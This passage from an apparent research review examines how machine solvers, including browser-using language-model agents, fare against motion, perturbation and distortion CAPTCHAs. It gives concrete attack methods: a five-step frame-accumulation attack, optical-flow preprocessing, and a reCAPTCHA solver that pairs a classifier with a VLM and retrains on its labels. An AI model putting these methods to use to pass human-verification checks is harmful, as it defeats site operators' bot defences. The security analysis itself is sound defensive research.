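- **Biological motion.** A few dots follow the body of a moving person, recorded by motion capture, among other drifting dots. The user names the action.

Thirty people each tried 60 of the challenges and together got 99.6% right. The attackers were general-purpose models that operated a web browser. Ten of them did so through a program called Browser Use and scored between 13.8% and 16.8%, while guessing would give 16.7%.

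Three models were also tested with their makers' own computer-use tools. With these, GPT-5.4 scored 20.8%, or about 125 correct answers, compared with 100 expected from guessing. The paper's abstract gives the best agent's score as 16.8%. Guessing would score 20.8% or higher in roughly one run in 300, but one such result is less surprising when 13 agents are tested. GPT-5.4 had at best a slight advantage over guessing.

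Seven of the ten Browser Use agents scored exactly 13.5% on the coherent-motion level, most likely because they kept choosing the same position in the list of answers, which was right 27 times out of 200. Their scores therefore probably don't measure how well they perceived the videos.

Zhang and colleagues made a second version of all 600 challenges without the background dots. The questions, answers and web page stayed the same, so the difference in scores between the two versions measures the camouflage's effect.

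| Level | Browser Use agents, full challenge | Browser Use agents, no background | People, full challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent motion | 13.5–17.0% | 79.0–100% | 100% |
| Structural motion | 13.5–17.0% | 22.5–75.5% | 100% |
| Biological motion | 14.5–20.5% | 13.0–29.5% | 98.8% |

The camouflage accounts for almost all the difficulty of the coherent-motion level. Without it, the agents could operate the page and read the text. However, dots on an empty background form readable letters even in a still picture, so this control does not show that the agents could see movement.

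On the biological-motion level, removing the background raised the best score only to 29.5%, so the agents also had trouble recognising an action from a few dots. Training on such figures could remove this weakness, and any attacker can generate them from public motion-capture recordings.

Browser agents usually look at one screenshot at a time, and a single screenshot of a full coherent-motion challenge shows only noise. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave the models frames directly from the video, at ten per second. Scores rose only to between 17.0% and 20.9%. The models no longer had to operate the page, but they saw only a third of the frames, since the videos run at 30 per second. In SpookyBench, people's accuracy fell from 95.6% at 30 frames per second to 59.4% at ten (35.8% for words), so the lower frame rate would also have made similar videos much harder for people.

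A single MVCAP challenge is weak because a random guess is right one time in six. Requiring three correct answers in a row would lower the pass rate for guessing to about 0.5%, while people would still pass almost 99% of the time. This high human pass rate is the design's main advantage over hidden-image illusions, which many people fail to recognise.

MVCAP's threat model covers only an attacker whose language model works through the web page. It leaves out someone who records the video and runs a program on it, or trains a solver on generated examples. Zhang and colleagues call motion a "robust foundation" for telling people from machines, but their experiments support this only for general agents that were not trained on the test. They also say they do not claim that machines will never solve it.

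The newest models they tested were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. No results appear to exist for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable on either MVCAP or SpookyBench. An agent that can write and run code might not need to see the movement, because it could write a program to compare the frames. Fehrensen and Hubler's models solved more rotation puzzles once they could call a conventional program, so a test of newer agents should allow such tools.

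### Why fine-tuning failed on SpookyBench

The SpookyBench experiments included training, unlike those on MVCAP, and the results seem at first to favour the defender. Upadhyay and colleagues fine-tuned two video-language models, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on 400 videos for up to 30 passes through the data. Both still scored 0% on the test videos. Training on 100 or 1,100 videos gave the same result.

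Yet untrained models did much better when the researchers marked the boundaries between different movements on the noisy frames. They found these boundaries with a standard method from 2003 for estimating optical flow, which is the direction and distance that each part of the picture moves between frames. Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 0% to 51.54% and GPT-4o from 0% to 59.10%. For single objects, GPT-4o reached 83.33%. Only the videos of moving scenes remained hard, at 1.75% and 3.51%, because a walking person or a turning bicycle contains many movements at once and the boundaries break into fragments.

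The second result matters more to an attacker. If an untrained model passes half the time after a standard preprocessing step, the defence is broken, regardless of how well the model does when fine-tuned without that step.

Upadhyay and colleagues attribute the failure of fine-tuning to the models' architecture. Most video-language models extract visual features from each frame, then combine them over time. Features such as edges and textures are useless in a frame of pure noise, so the models may have nothing useful to combine. If that is right, more training on raw frames would not help.

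The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't rule out others, such as a shortage of training data. The researchers argue that 1,100 videos should have been enough for at least some learning. But the model has to learn to detect movement, assemble a silhouette and read it, with only the final word as guidance. Other solvers needed far more examples for easier tasks. Ye and colleagues used 200,000 synthetic images for each text CAPTCHA, and the ReCAP models trained on about 150,000 solved puzzles. SpookyBench's generator can produce unlimited videos, so a larger experiment was possible.

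Another experiment used 1,000 clips to train two vision models, V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3, on the simpler yes-or-no task of detecting whether the noise contained any shape. Both stayed close to 50% accuracy, the result of guessing. This looks like stronger evidence, since the models did not have to read anything.

The resolution of the clips weakens this evidence. They measured 256 by 256 pixels, whereas the original videos measure 960 by 540 and have speckles one to three pixels wide. If the researchers shrank the frames to fit, each new pixel averaged about eight old ones, which would have blurred much of the noise into grey.

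Even on a set of only 100 clips, the models got just 52% to 53% of their training examples right. Networks of this size can normally memorise the answers for 100 clips, even random answers, so the training itself may have gone wrong. V-JEPA 2 also processes several frames together from the start, so the explanation about separate frames fits it poorly. A third model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 0% on the same yes-or-no question. Guessing yes or no would have scored about 50%, so Qwen3-VL-8B must have given unusable answers or been wrong every time.

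Sparse frame sampling is another possible cause, but it cannot be the only reason the untrained models failed, because they scored 0% at every rate from 1 to 30 frames per second. These tests did not include the fine-tuned models. A model that has learned to compare frames could still need frames that are close together in time.

*Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) offers some support for the pessimistic view. It describes fine-tuning two Qwen models to tell whether an ordinary video was playing forwards or backwards. Accuracy stayed near 50% whether the models were trained on 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 clips. The failure on SpookyBench is therefore not unique to noise, and ordinary fine-tuning on a few thousand examples may be the wrong way to teach a model about time.

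### Models built or trained to detect movement

A different kind of model finds moving shapes in random dots without having seen any in training. In *Object segmentation from common fate*, Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge (2024) tested a 1998 motion-energy model that neuroscientists designed to describe cells in the visual cortex. The model treats a video as a block of frames stacked one behind another. A still dot leaves a line that runs straight back through the block, and a moving dot leaves a slanted one. The model's filters respond to particular slants, and so to particular directions and speeds.

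Tangemann and colleagues trained a second network to mark the moving object from the filters' output, using 901 computer-generated videos of everyday objects in front of realistic backgrounds. They replaced each test video with 500 dots that moved in the same way but did not reveal the object in any single frame. They repeated the experiment with 40 modern optical-flow models in place of the filters.

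The score in the table is the area shared by the predicted and true shapes, divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect prediction scores 1.

| Source of motion information | Ordinary videos | Random dots |
|---|---|---|
| Motion-energy model, original settings | 0.759 | 0.600 |
| Best optical-flow model on dots (GMFlow) | 0.885 | 0.381 |
| Best optical-flow model on ordinary videos (FlowFormer++) | 0.908 | 0.092 |
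| Motion-energy network trained from scratch | 0.593 | 0.027 |

In a separate test, twelve people watched a one-second video of dots and chose which of two shapes they had seen. The motion-energy model did at least as well as they did, and every optical-flow model did worse.

The last row is relevant to the dispute about architecture because the network trained from scratch had the same structure as the successful model and differed only in its weights. A design that can detect shapes in moving dots may therefore fail to learn to do so if its training videos also contain colours and textures that make the task easier. An adaptive attacker would first train a model on dots, which Tangemann and colleagues did not do.

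Two differences may explain why optical flow helped a great deal on SpookyBench but not in this experiment. SpookyBench's noise keeps sliding in two fixed directions, whereas each dot in this experiment disappeared after eight frames. The 40 optical-flow models were also all neural networks, while SpookyBench used an older method that had learned nothing about how ordinary objects look.

Research on later models gives further reason to doubt that video-language models are incapable of using movement:

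- *ORDO* (2026) trained models on examples whose answers depend on the order of the frames, while the vision encoder stayed frozen. Before training, simple classifiers could already tell from the internal states of two models whether an object was speeding up or slowing down, with accuracies of 84% and 80%. The information was there, but the models did not use it well in their answers. After training, they chose correctly between the two options 90% and 84% of the time.
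- *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) found that most video models could not tell whether a single object was moving left, right, up or down. Training that also made a model predict the movement between neighbouring frames raised accuracy from 25.9% to 85.9%.
- *Watch, Don't Glance* (2026) gave models 16 frames of a video in the right order and then in a scrambled one. Scrambling cost Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Gemma-4-31B about ten points each, so both made some use of the order.

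All three worked with objects that are visible in each frame. Models still have trouble with this, though it is much easier than finding an object in noise. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), eight models correctly identified how a camera had moved only 13.7% to 24.3% of the time, compared with 98% for people and 16.7% for guessing. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) removed texture and shape from natural clips in which video networks could follow movement, and the networks' internal representations of the movement collapsed.

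Other recent models learn from motion alone or analyse it directly. *The TIME Machine* (2026) trained a network entirely on the paths of simulated points, using up to 10,000 times less video than comparable models. *GenMatter* (2026) groups moving dots into objects, and its judgments on 27 random-dot videos resembled those of people. Neither is a CAPTCHA solver, but both show that a model can use motion without ordinary visible objects.

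An attacker would therefore have little reason to fine-tune a general model on raw noise. A fixed motion detector followed by a small trained network looks more promising and takes little computation to train. In Tangemann and colleagues' experiment, training the small network took between two and six hours on one graphics card, depending on the motion model.

### NuCaptcha and the emerging image

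NuCaptcha, the first video CAPTCHA in wide use, served millions of challenges a day by 2012. It showed text moving across a video, such as waves on a beach, and asked the user to type the red letters. Unlike MVCAP, it left the letters visible in each frame. Their movement was supposed to make them harder for a program to separate and read.

Movement also helped the attacker, because each frame gave another view of the same letters. In *Security and Usability Challenges of Moving-Object CAPTCHAs*, Xu, Reynaga and colleagues (2012) first tried a simple attack that picked ten frames, found the red pixels, cut them into three equal parts and combined a neural network's guesses. The attack correctly identified all three letters in 36.3% of 4,000 challenges.

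Their better attack tracked small corners and other distinctive points from frame to frame. Points on the same letter keep roughly the same distance from one another, so the program could group them into letters even where the letters overlapped. It then masked the letter it had identified with the most confidence and read the others again. The attack passed 77.0% of 200 challenges after training on 300 videos the researchers had labelled by hand.

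*How we broke the nucaptcha video scheme* (Bursztein, 2012) reported a success rate of about 90% for a separate attack. Reading 50 versions of the same letters and voting among the answers was enough to reach 83%. Bursztein proposed adding moving decoys with the same visible properties as the real letters, so that a program could not identify which object to follow. He thought a confusing background alone would not work, because optical flow could separate it from the letters.

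Xu and colleagues tried to repair the original design by lengthening the text to 23 characters, pushing the letters closer together or making them nearly transparent. Making each change strong enough to cut their attack's pass rate to 5%, which is still far too high, significantly reduced the number of challenges people solved.

Their more radical replacement used an "emerging image", a picture that people recognise as a whole although its parts look meaningless separately. To make each frame, the program generates random noise, strengthens it near the outlines of the letters and converts the result to black and white, leaving only broken pieces of outline. These pieces keep changing, so the tracking program had no stable points to follow and solved none of 100 challenges. In a study with 25 people, success rates and solving times did not differ significantly from those for the NuCaptcha-style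 version, although participants liked the new version less.

The score of zero came from an attack designed for a different CAPTCHA. Five years later, Gao, Mohamed and colleagues (2017), in *Emerging-Image Motion CAPTCHAs*, built one for the replacement:

1. Record the frames and convert them to black and white.
2. Lay about 25 frames over one another to find the background scene, which hardly moves, and remove it.
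3. Shift two or three neighbouring frames by the distance the word has travelled between them, and add them together.
4. Compare several of these combined pictures and keep the pixels that recur, since the outline returns and most of the noise does not.
5. Match the recovered outlines to stored templates of letters.

The attack passed up to 89.2% of challenges, depending on the settings. Most of the challenges came from the group's own reconstruction of the CAPTCHA, because the published description left out some settings. The group also tested a limited number of original samples. The attack passed about 67% of 101 four-character strings. The program cut the text into equal parts, so it did worse when a string mixed wide letters such as W with narrow ones such as J.

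This worked because a flat letter's outline stays almost the same as it moves, so pieces from different frames fit together after a small shift. A designer can't prevent this by making the letters move or turn very fast. Gao and colleagues point out that a letter turning 10 degrees per frame would turn 150 degrees in half a second, and people could hardly read it. Letters slow enough for people to read change so little between neighbouring frames that a program can combine them.

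Gao and colleagues propose a fix in which the letters turn and change size as if they were solid objects, in front of a scene with larger movements. The outline then changes between frames, so adding frames together blurs it. They argue that this version resists their attack and almost all other attacks that accumulate information over time, but they also found it harder for people to use.

MVCAP's coherent-motion level seems the most vulnerable to this kind of attack, because its text keeps a fixed outline while the dots move. Comparing neighbouring frames should separate the text from the background, and general models could already read the isolated text in the control experiment. The rotating objects would be harder because their outlines change, as they do in Gao and colleagues' fix. The moving people consist of so few dots that a solver would have to follow individual points and learn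 which paths belong to a body. No published study appears to have tried a trained solver or a frame-comparison program on any of the three levels.

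## Repeated rounds between a defence and a retraining solver

Hidden-image and motion challenges exploit weaknesses that many models share. An operator can also target one solver by computing a small change to each picture that makes the solver answer wrongly. These changes, called adversarial perturbations, can cut the solver's accuracy to zero while people still recognise the pictures easily. The attacker can then retrain the solver on the changed pictures, and the operator can compute new changes against the retrained version. Most experiments stop after one or two of these steps, but Salman and Bicakci simulated a year of them.

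### Computing a perturbation

A classifier's loss measures how far its answer is from the right one. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the loss. To make an adversarial perturbation, a program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss.

Salman and Bicakci used projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts the picture in small steps. Let x be the picture, y its right label, f the classifier, L the loss and δₖ the perturbation after k steps. The next perturbation is

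δₖ₊₁ = Π[δₖ + α × sign(∇L(f(x + δₖ), y))].

The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves by the same step α. Π limits each pixel's total change to ε. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, Salman and Bicakci moved each pixel by 1 level per step, for ten steps from a random start. They allowed a total change of 4 levels, so a pixel with a brightness of 100 could end anywhere between 96 and 104.

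Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many pixels. Suppose a classifier chooses between "bus" and "car" by adding up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. Random changes of 4 levels shift the sum by only about 4, because most of them cancel out. If every pixel instead moves 4 levels in the direction that favours the wrong answer, the sum shifts by 10,000 × 0.01 × 4, or 400. Real networks are more complicated, but *Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) cites the explanation that these networks behave largely linearly.

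PGD needs the classifier's gradient, but an operator seldom has a copy of the attacker's solver. The operator can instead compute the perturbation on a substitute model and rely on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one model to cause errors in others. Transfer is unreliable when the perturbation has to be nearly invisible.

A CAPTCHA can also use visible changes. Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Through the Mask*, laid semi-transparent patterns of circles, diamonds or squares over photographs, imitating pictures they had collected from the CAPTCHA service hCaptcha. On photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, circles at 50% opacity lowered the accuracy of five leading image models by 70 to 91 percentage points. The patterns were made without gradients and reduced every model's accuracy, though by different amounts. On larger photographs, diamonds at the same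 opacity lowered one model's accuracy by 69 points and another's by only 7. Jabary and colleagues did not test people. They also did not fine-tune any model on masked pictures, so the result applies only to solvers that have never trained on the patterns.

### Solvers that filter or retrain

Shi and colleagues tested several responses that an informed attacker might try. Their challenges consisted of four handwritten digits, and a small network trained on 50,000 unperturbed examples passed 95.87% of them. Standard perturbations cut the pass rate to zero. But when the attacker smoothed the picture and turned each pixel fully black or white, the pass rate on one kind of perturbation rose back to 94.15%. This very simple processing works because a solver needs only a digit's shape and can discard almost everything else.

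They then designed perturbations that survive such filtering. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of patterns that repeat a few or many times across it. Their program changes the patterns that repeat many times and leaves alone those that repeat only a few times, which carry the basic shape of each digit. In the resulting picture, the changes affect the edges of the digits, where smoothing cannot undo them. Against these perturbations, the best combination of solver and filter passed 38.5% of challenges, and most passed far fewer.

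Retraining helped the attacker more than filtering did on the network used for this test. The operator computed the perturbations on one network, and the attacker trained another on perturbed examples from several networks. The retrained solver passed 21.3% to 28.4% of challenges, depending on the perturbation method, if those networks did not include the operator's, and 39.4% to 48.6% if they did.

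Shi and colleagues consider their design resilient because an attacker would have trouble guessing the operator's method and collecting suitable source pictures. But even the solver that had never seen the operator's network breaks the test by the usual 1% threshold. Longer strings would help only somewhat, since a pass rate of 28.4% on four characters implies about 73% per character, or roughly 15% on six characters. Shi and colleagues did not test retraining on photographs because it required too much computation.

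In *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) made much larger changes, up to a tenth of the brightness range. Their generator mixes pixels from the right character with some from a misleading one and places the result on a background picture. It then computes a perturbation that still works when the picture shifts slightly or changes size, which improves transfer to other networks. Networks trained on ordinary versions of these characters recognised at most 7% of the perturbed ones. People passed 91.25% of 400 four-character challenges.

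Shao and colleagues also trained five networks on perturbed examples. Four recognised between 2% and 4% of characters. The fifth recognised 17.7%, which would give it a pass rate of about 0.1% on a four-character CAPTCHA. However, the networks were trained on a simpler perturbation without the mixing of characters, so they had still not trained on the actual defence.

Shao and colleagues also tested a more realistic attack, in which an attacker had collected 1,000 finished challenges and paid people to label them. After training on these, six networks recognised between 1.8% and 10.9% of characters in new challenges. Guessing among the 55 possible characters would get 1.8% right. However, the new challenges had different backgrounds from the labelled ones, and the paper gives no score for unseen challenges with the old backgrounds. The experiment therefore can't show whether the perturbation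 or the change of background caused the low scores.

The training set was also small, with a thousand examples, or about 18 per character. Four of the six networks got every training example right but failed on most new ones, which suggests that they had memorised the pictures. A fifth did no better than guessing even on its training examples, so its training had evidently failed. An attacker with access to the generator could make far more examples.

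Some defenders adjust the perturbation to the solver they face. Shao and colleagues describe one such system, from *Text Captcha Is Dead?* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2020), that queries models inferred from the attackers' behaviour. They note that solvers still recognised more than 30% of its challenges. Tests against informed solvers remain uncommon. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 designs and listed only five as tested against a solver that deliberately adapted to the defence.

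### A classifier with a slower model behind it

Salman and Bicakci's solver uses two models to label the tiles in a reCAPTCHA puzzle. The faster one is the classifier that Plesner and colleagues had fine-tuned and published. If the classifier gives its best label a probability of at least 0.70, the solver accepts that label. Otherwise a seven-billion-parameter VLM labels the tile. The VLM also labels every tile when the puzzle asks for an object that is not one of the classifier's categories.

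They compared the models on 893 tiles that neither had trained on. Each model had to name the main object in the tile.

| | Classifier alone | VLM alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 16 classes | 75.5% | 80.5% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy on 12 classes the classifier knows | 83.1% | 78.3% | 85.0% |
| Share of tiles sent to the VLM | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Average time per tile | 4 ms | 225 ms | 71 ms |

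The combination does better than either model because the two make different mistakes. The classifier recognised only 68.9% of motorcycles and often called them bicycles, probably because its training data had 27 motorcycles and 726 bicycles. The VLM recognised 93.2% of motorcycles but only 41.9% of crosswalks, because it tended to name another object in the scene instead of the road markings. The classifier recognised 90.5% of crosswalks.

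The VLM's answers also serve as training labels, which is how the classifier learned to recognise taxis. But training on a new class can make a network worse at recognising the old ones. Salman and Bicakci limited this effect by including an equal number of pictures from each old class. Even so, the classifier's accuracy on its old classes fell from 83.1% to 76.3% after training on five taxi pictures, and to 65.9% after five boat pictures. Larger training sets reduced the drop.

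### Recovery from a single attack

The published classifier is an obvious target for a defender. Salman and Bicakci ran PGD against it separately for each picture, and its accuracy fell from 83% to zero. The same perturbed pictures lowered the VLM's accuracy only from 78.7% to 75.0%. The VLM has a different structure and training history, so a change that raises the classifier's loss has little systematic effect on it.

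The VLM can therefore label the perturbed pictures that the classifier gets wrong. To measure how much the VLM's labelling errors matter, the researchers retrained one version of the classifier on the VLM's labels and another on the true labels. They trained both versions on perturbed and ordinary copies of each picture, then tested them on new pictures perturbed against the original classifier.

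| Perturbed pictures in training | Accuracy on perturbed pictures, VLM labels | Accuracy on perturbed pictures, true labels | Accuracy on ordinary pictures, VLM labels | Accuracy on ordinary pictures, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| 442 | 27.8% | 32.6% | 72.1% | 80.4% |
| 897 | 47.8% | 57.4% | 74.0% | 80.4% |
| 1,794 | 57.0% | 66.8% | 72.5% | 80.1% |
| 4,498 | 62.5% | 69.7% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
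| 10,790 | 65.0% | 71.0% | 73.1% | 77.7% |

Most of the recovery came from the first 1,794 pictures, or about 200 puzzles at nine tiles each. A real attacker would probably need more puzzles, because the experiment used similar numbers of pictures from every class, whereas a live service may show some objects much more often than others.

Even with the largest training set, the classifier scored below the VLM's 75.0% on perturbed pictures. An attacker who cared only about accuracy could therefore send every tile to the VLM during an attack. Retraining is useful mainly because it makes the classifier usable again, and the classifier answers about fifty times as fast as the VLM.

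### Twelve simulated months

In that experiment the defender attacked once and then stopped. A real defender could compute a new perturbation against the retrained classifier. Salman and Bicakci simulated twelve rounds of this contest, one for each month of a year:

1. The defender trains a copy of the solver's classifier, starting from the published model and using the same data and training procedure.
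2. The defender runs PGD against the copy to produce newly perturbed pictures.
3. The solver's classifier tries to label those pictures. Its score is the accuracy before retraining.
4. A teacher labels the pictures and the classifier retrains on them. Its new score is the accuracy after retraining.

The defender could reproduce everything except the VLM's labels and, in half of the simulations, the order of the solver's training examples. Training updates the weights after each small batch of examples, so two networks trained on the same examples in different orders end up with different weights. For comparison, in half of the simulations the researchers replaced the VLM with a teacher that always gave the true label.

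| Teacher | Training order | Average accuracy before retraining | Average accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Known to the defender | 28.4% | 60.1% |
| Perfect | Unknown | 52.9% | 64.2% |
| VLM | Known to the defender | 58.2% | 62.3% |
| VLM | Unknown | 58.9% | 62.3% |

In some months the new perturbation cut a classifier's accuracy almost to zero. After retraining, however, average accuracy reached 60% to 64% in every variant, including the one in which the defender had an almost exact copy. This was still about 20 points below the 83% the classifier had scored on ordinary pictures before the contest began.

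The scores before retraining show how well each classifier withstood a perturbation it had not trained on. The classifier trained on the VLM's labels scored about twice as high as the near-copy trained on perfect labels, although the VLM labelled only about 70% of the attacked training pictures correctly. The wrong labels helped because they made the solver differ from the defender's copy, which had trained on different labels.

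Salman and Bicakci measured the match by comparing the two networks' gradients at the end of the year. An alignment of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. With a perfect teacher and a known training order, the alignment was 0.42. An unknown order lowered it to 0.07, and the VLM's labels alone lowered it to 0.02.

In the bus-or-car example, a defender with the classifier's exact weights could shift the sum by 400. With a copy that had the right sign for 71% of the weights, 71% of the pixel changes would push the sum in the intended direction and 29% would push it back, giving an alignment of 0.42 and a shift of 168. With an alignment of 0.02, the shift would be only 8, little more than random noise achieves. These numbers do not carry over to a real network, which is not linear, but changes cancel there too.

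Changing only the training order also gives this protection, raising the perfect-teacher classifier from 28.4% to 52.9% before retraining. Once the VLM supplied the labels, hiding the order added almost nothing. The protection depends on the defender being unable to reproduce the network, which the VLM's mistakes already ensure. The remaining difference between 52.9% and 58.9% may be partly due to chance in the training, so it is weak evidence that a poor teacher is better than a good one. The poor teacher also lowered the classifier's score on ordinary pictures by 2 to 6 points.

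The protection depends on the defender not knowing the teacher. The teacher is a VLM with open weights, so a defender who identified it and its prompt could label pictures in the same way and train a closer copy. The simulation excluded this possibility by assumption.

These scores are for the classifier alone, and the complete solver can still pass uncertain tiles to the VLM. That works only if the classifier is uncertain when it is wrong. With ordinary training, it became so overconfident that it gave 28% of its predictions a probability of exactly 1, and the solver sent only 4% of attacked tiles to the VLM. The researchers prevented this with label smoothing, which trains a network towards a probability slightly below 1 for the given label. The solver then sent 29% to 46% of attacked tiles to the VLM. For the classifier with VLM labels, this raised accuracy before retraining from 58.2%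 to 70.2%, which limited the damage from a new perturbation.

### From tiles to whole puzzles

All the figures from the simulated year are accuracies on single tiles, but an operator needs the solver's pass rate. The formula used for Asirra, which assumes independent errors, gives the complete solver a pass rate of 0.854⁹, or about 24%, on nine tiles without any attack.

Salman and Bicakci got a very different result when they tested the solver on Google's demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2, where it solved 181 of 206 puzzles (87.9%) at the first attempt. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between about 83% and 92%. If the nine-tile formula were right, the solver would have needed 98.6% accuracy per tile to get this result.

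As with Plesner and colleagues' solver, part of the difference arises because a puzzle does not require the right name for every tile. If it asks for bicycles, calling a bus a car does no harm. Suppose four tiles contain the target and five do not, and suppose the solver's wrong labels are spread evenly over the 15 other classes. It has to name all four targets correctly and must not give any of the other five tiles the target's name:

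0.854⁴ × (1 − 0.146/15)⁵ ≈ 51%.

This already doubles the estimate. Live puzzles are also clearer than the test tiles, according to Salman and Bicakci. Correct tiles usually show an obvious example of the target, and the others show something plainly different. The tile test includes scenes with several objects but accepts only one as the answer. For one picture labelled "car", the VLM answered "boat", and a boat was visible on the road.

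Errors may also cluster in difficult puzzles. If the solver labelled every tile correctly in half the puzzles and 70.8% of tiles in the other half, its average accuracy would still be 85.4%. But it would pass all the easy puzzles and about 4% of the difficult ones, for a pass rate of 52%. The live puzzles also included types that the tile test did not cover. In 66 of the live puzzles, new pictures replaced the selected tiles, and the solver had to keep checking the grid until no targets remained.

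The solver passed all 100 live sessions, but it could retry after a failure, as in Plesner and colleagues' test. Twenty sessions needed at least one reload. The median time was 17.1 seconds per puzzle and 35.2 seconds per session.

The live test did not include the perturbations from the simulation, so the live pass rate at a tile accuracy of 62% is unknown. The nine-tile formula gives 1.4%, and the calculation with four targets gives about 13%. Both are above the usual 1% threshold, but an attacker would need far more attempts per pass at the lower rate. The live results also show that even the four-target estimate can be far too low.

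### A less restricted defender

The simulated defender attacked only the classifier, so the VLM could supply labels all year. A defender could also run PGD against an open-weight VLM, or compute one perturbation that raises the loss of both models, but no round tested either approach. The VLM's 75.0% accuracy shows that it withstands a perturbation made for another model, but is little evidence of how it would handle one made for the VLM itself.

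General models are also vulnerable to cruder changes. Salman and Bicakci cite results for Halligan, a solver built on GPT-4o. Its solve rates fell by about 15 to 50 percentage points when researchers added distractions such as random noise or advertising banners. A similar loss would make the VLM a much worse teacher and weaken the solver's fallback for tiles the classifier cannot label.

The solver might still recover without the VLM, because the attacker could pay people to label the pictures. Careful human labels should come close to the true labels in the experiment, and labelling about 200 puzzles would probably take a few hours each month. A perturbation that defeats every general model but leaves the picture clear to people would therefore make each round more expensive without preventing it.

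The defender also used the same kind of transformation throughout. The perturbations changed each month, but PGD generated them all within the same limit of 4 brightness levels, so what the classifier learned in one round could help in the next. A CAPTCHA operator has no reason to keep changes so small. Shao and colleagues allowed changes about six times as large, and Jabary and colleagues covered much of the picture with shapes. An operator could also switch between such methods, or switch more often than once a month.

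This may explain why retraining worked so much better for Salman and Bicakci than for Shao and colleagues. The retrained reCAPTCHA classifier was tested on pictures from the same collection as its training pictures, perturbed by the same method. The text solvers had to handle larger changes, and either their training used a different perturbation or their test used new backgrounds. The studies also differ in their pictures, networks and amounts of training data, so we cannot tell from them how much each difference contributed.

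## Changing the transformation and combining cues

Salman and Bicakci's solver recovered month after month partly because every perturbation came from the same method and stayed within the same limit. An operator can instead choose new transformation parameters within a range the attacker already knows, such as a different noise density. It can also keep the question but switch to a new kind of transformation, such as from noise to stripes, or it can set a new task, such as clicking on an animal's eyes rather than picking out the animal. How long a change keeps working depends on how much of the solver's earlier training remains useful.

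### New parameters within a known range

An attacker can prepare for new parameters by training on examples from the whole range. This technique, domain randomisation, comes from robotics, where engineers train models in simulation because real training data is scarce. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector entirely on simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures. They reasoned that if the simulated pictures varied enough, the model might treat the real world as another variation. In real scenes the detector was accurate to 1.5 centimetres, which was enough for a robot to grasp objects amid clutter.

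*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) expresses the technique as a formula. Let x be the property that matters, e the properties that don't, o(x, e) the resulting picture and y its label. Training minimises

L = E_e E_x E_{y|x,e} [ℓ(o(x, e), y)],

where each E is an average over random draws and ℓ measures the model's error. In a text CAPTCHA, x is the secret word, e is the set of transformation parameters, and y is the text the user should type. The right answer doesn't depend on e, so training pushes the solver to ignore it.

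Suppose an operator can set the noise density anywhere from 10% to 50%. A solver trained only at 20% may fail at 40%, but one trained on random densities across the whole range was trained on both, so switching between them doesn't help the operator. If the operator draws a new density for every challenge, the attacker doesn't need a generator, because the collected challenges already cover the range.

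Domain randomization works only if the variations used in training cover those in the data the model is later used on. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that engineers first calibrate a simulator against the real system so that its random variations cover the real ones. The same condition applied to attacks on text CAPTCHAs. Le and colleagues needed imitations that varied more than the real challenges, and Ye and colleagues' solver did badly on Google's test because their generator didn't reproduce its changing fonts. An attacker who doesn't know the real range can train on a deliberately wide one, but will need more training examples and may lose some accuracy.

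### A new kind of distortion

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested people and neural networks on photographs with twelve kinds of distortion, including blur, low contrast, rotation and noise. The people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or clock, so random guesses would be right 6.25% of the time. Three networks trained on ordinary photographs did worse than people on most of the distortions.

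The group then trained a separate network from scratch on each of several distortions. Each network beat people by a large margin on its own distortion but often failed on others. Uniform noise makes each pixel randomly brighter or darker, while salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black and others white. People see the two as similar, but a network trained on one scored close to chance on the other.

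Training on many distortions didn't prepare a network for a new one either. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight kinds of image each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Each network was highly accurate on the kinds of image it had trained on but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out of its training. A specialist network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

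A CAPTCHA operator can stop a trained solver at once with an unfamiliar distortion, but only until the attacker trains on it. Going back to an old distortion is unlikely to help, because one network can handle many distortions if it has trained on all of them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the number of possible distortions is unlimited, so nobody can train on every one in advance.

Their networks, however, were trained on a fairly small set of photographs. Current models are trained on enormous collections of web images, which already contain blur, noise and compression damage. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that the standard test distortions are therefore no longer new to such models. This is a problem for defences that rely on these common distortions. Uppur, Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *Improving CAPTCHA Robustness via Controlled Image Corruptions*, studied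 text challenges with elastic distortion, blur, noise and occlusion, and current models' training data probably includes at least the blur and noise.

Li and colleagues created six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The others add digital glitches, geometric shapes, stickers or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. They tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and compared them with 19 people who classified 11,400 pictures in a laboratory.

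The distortions were hard for many models, and scores varied much more between models than they did on older tests. But the best models matched or beat the best people without any training on these distortions, so an operator can't assume that a strange-looking distortion favours people.
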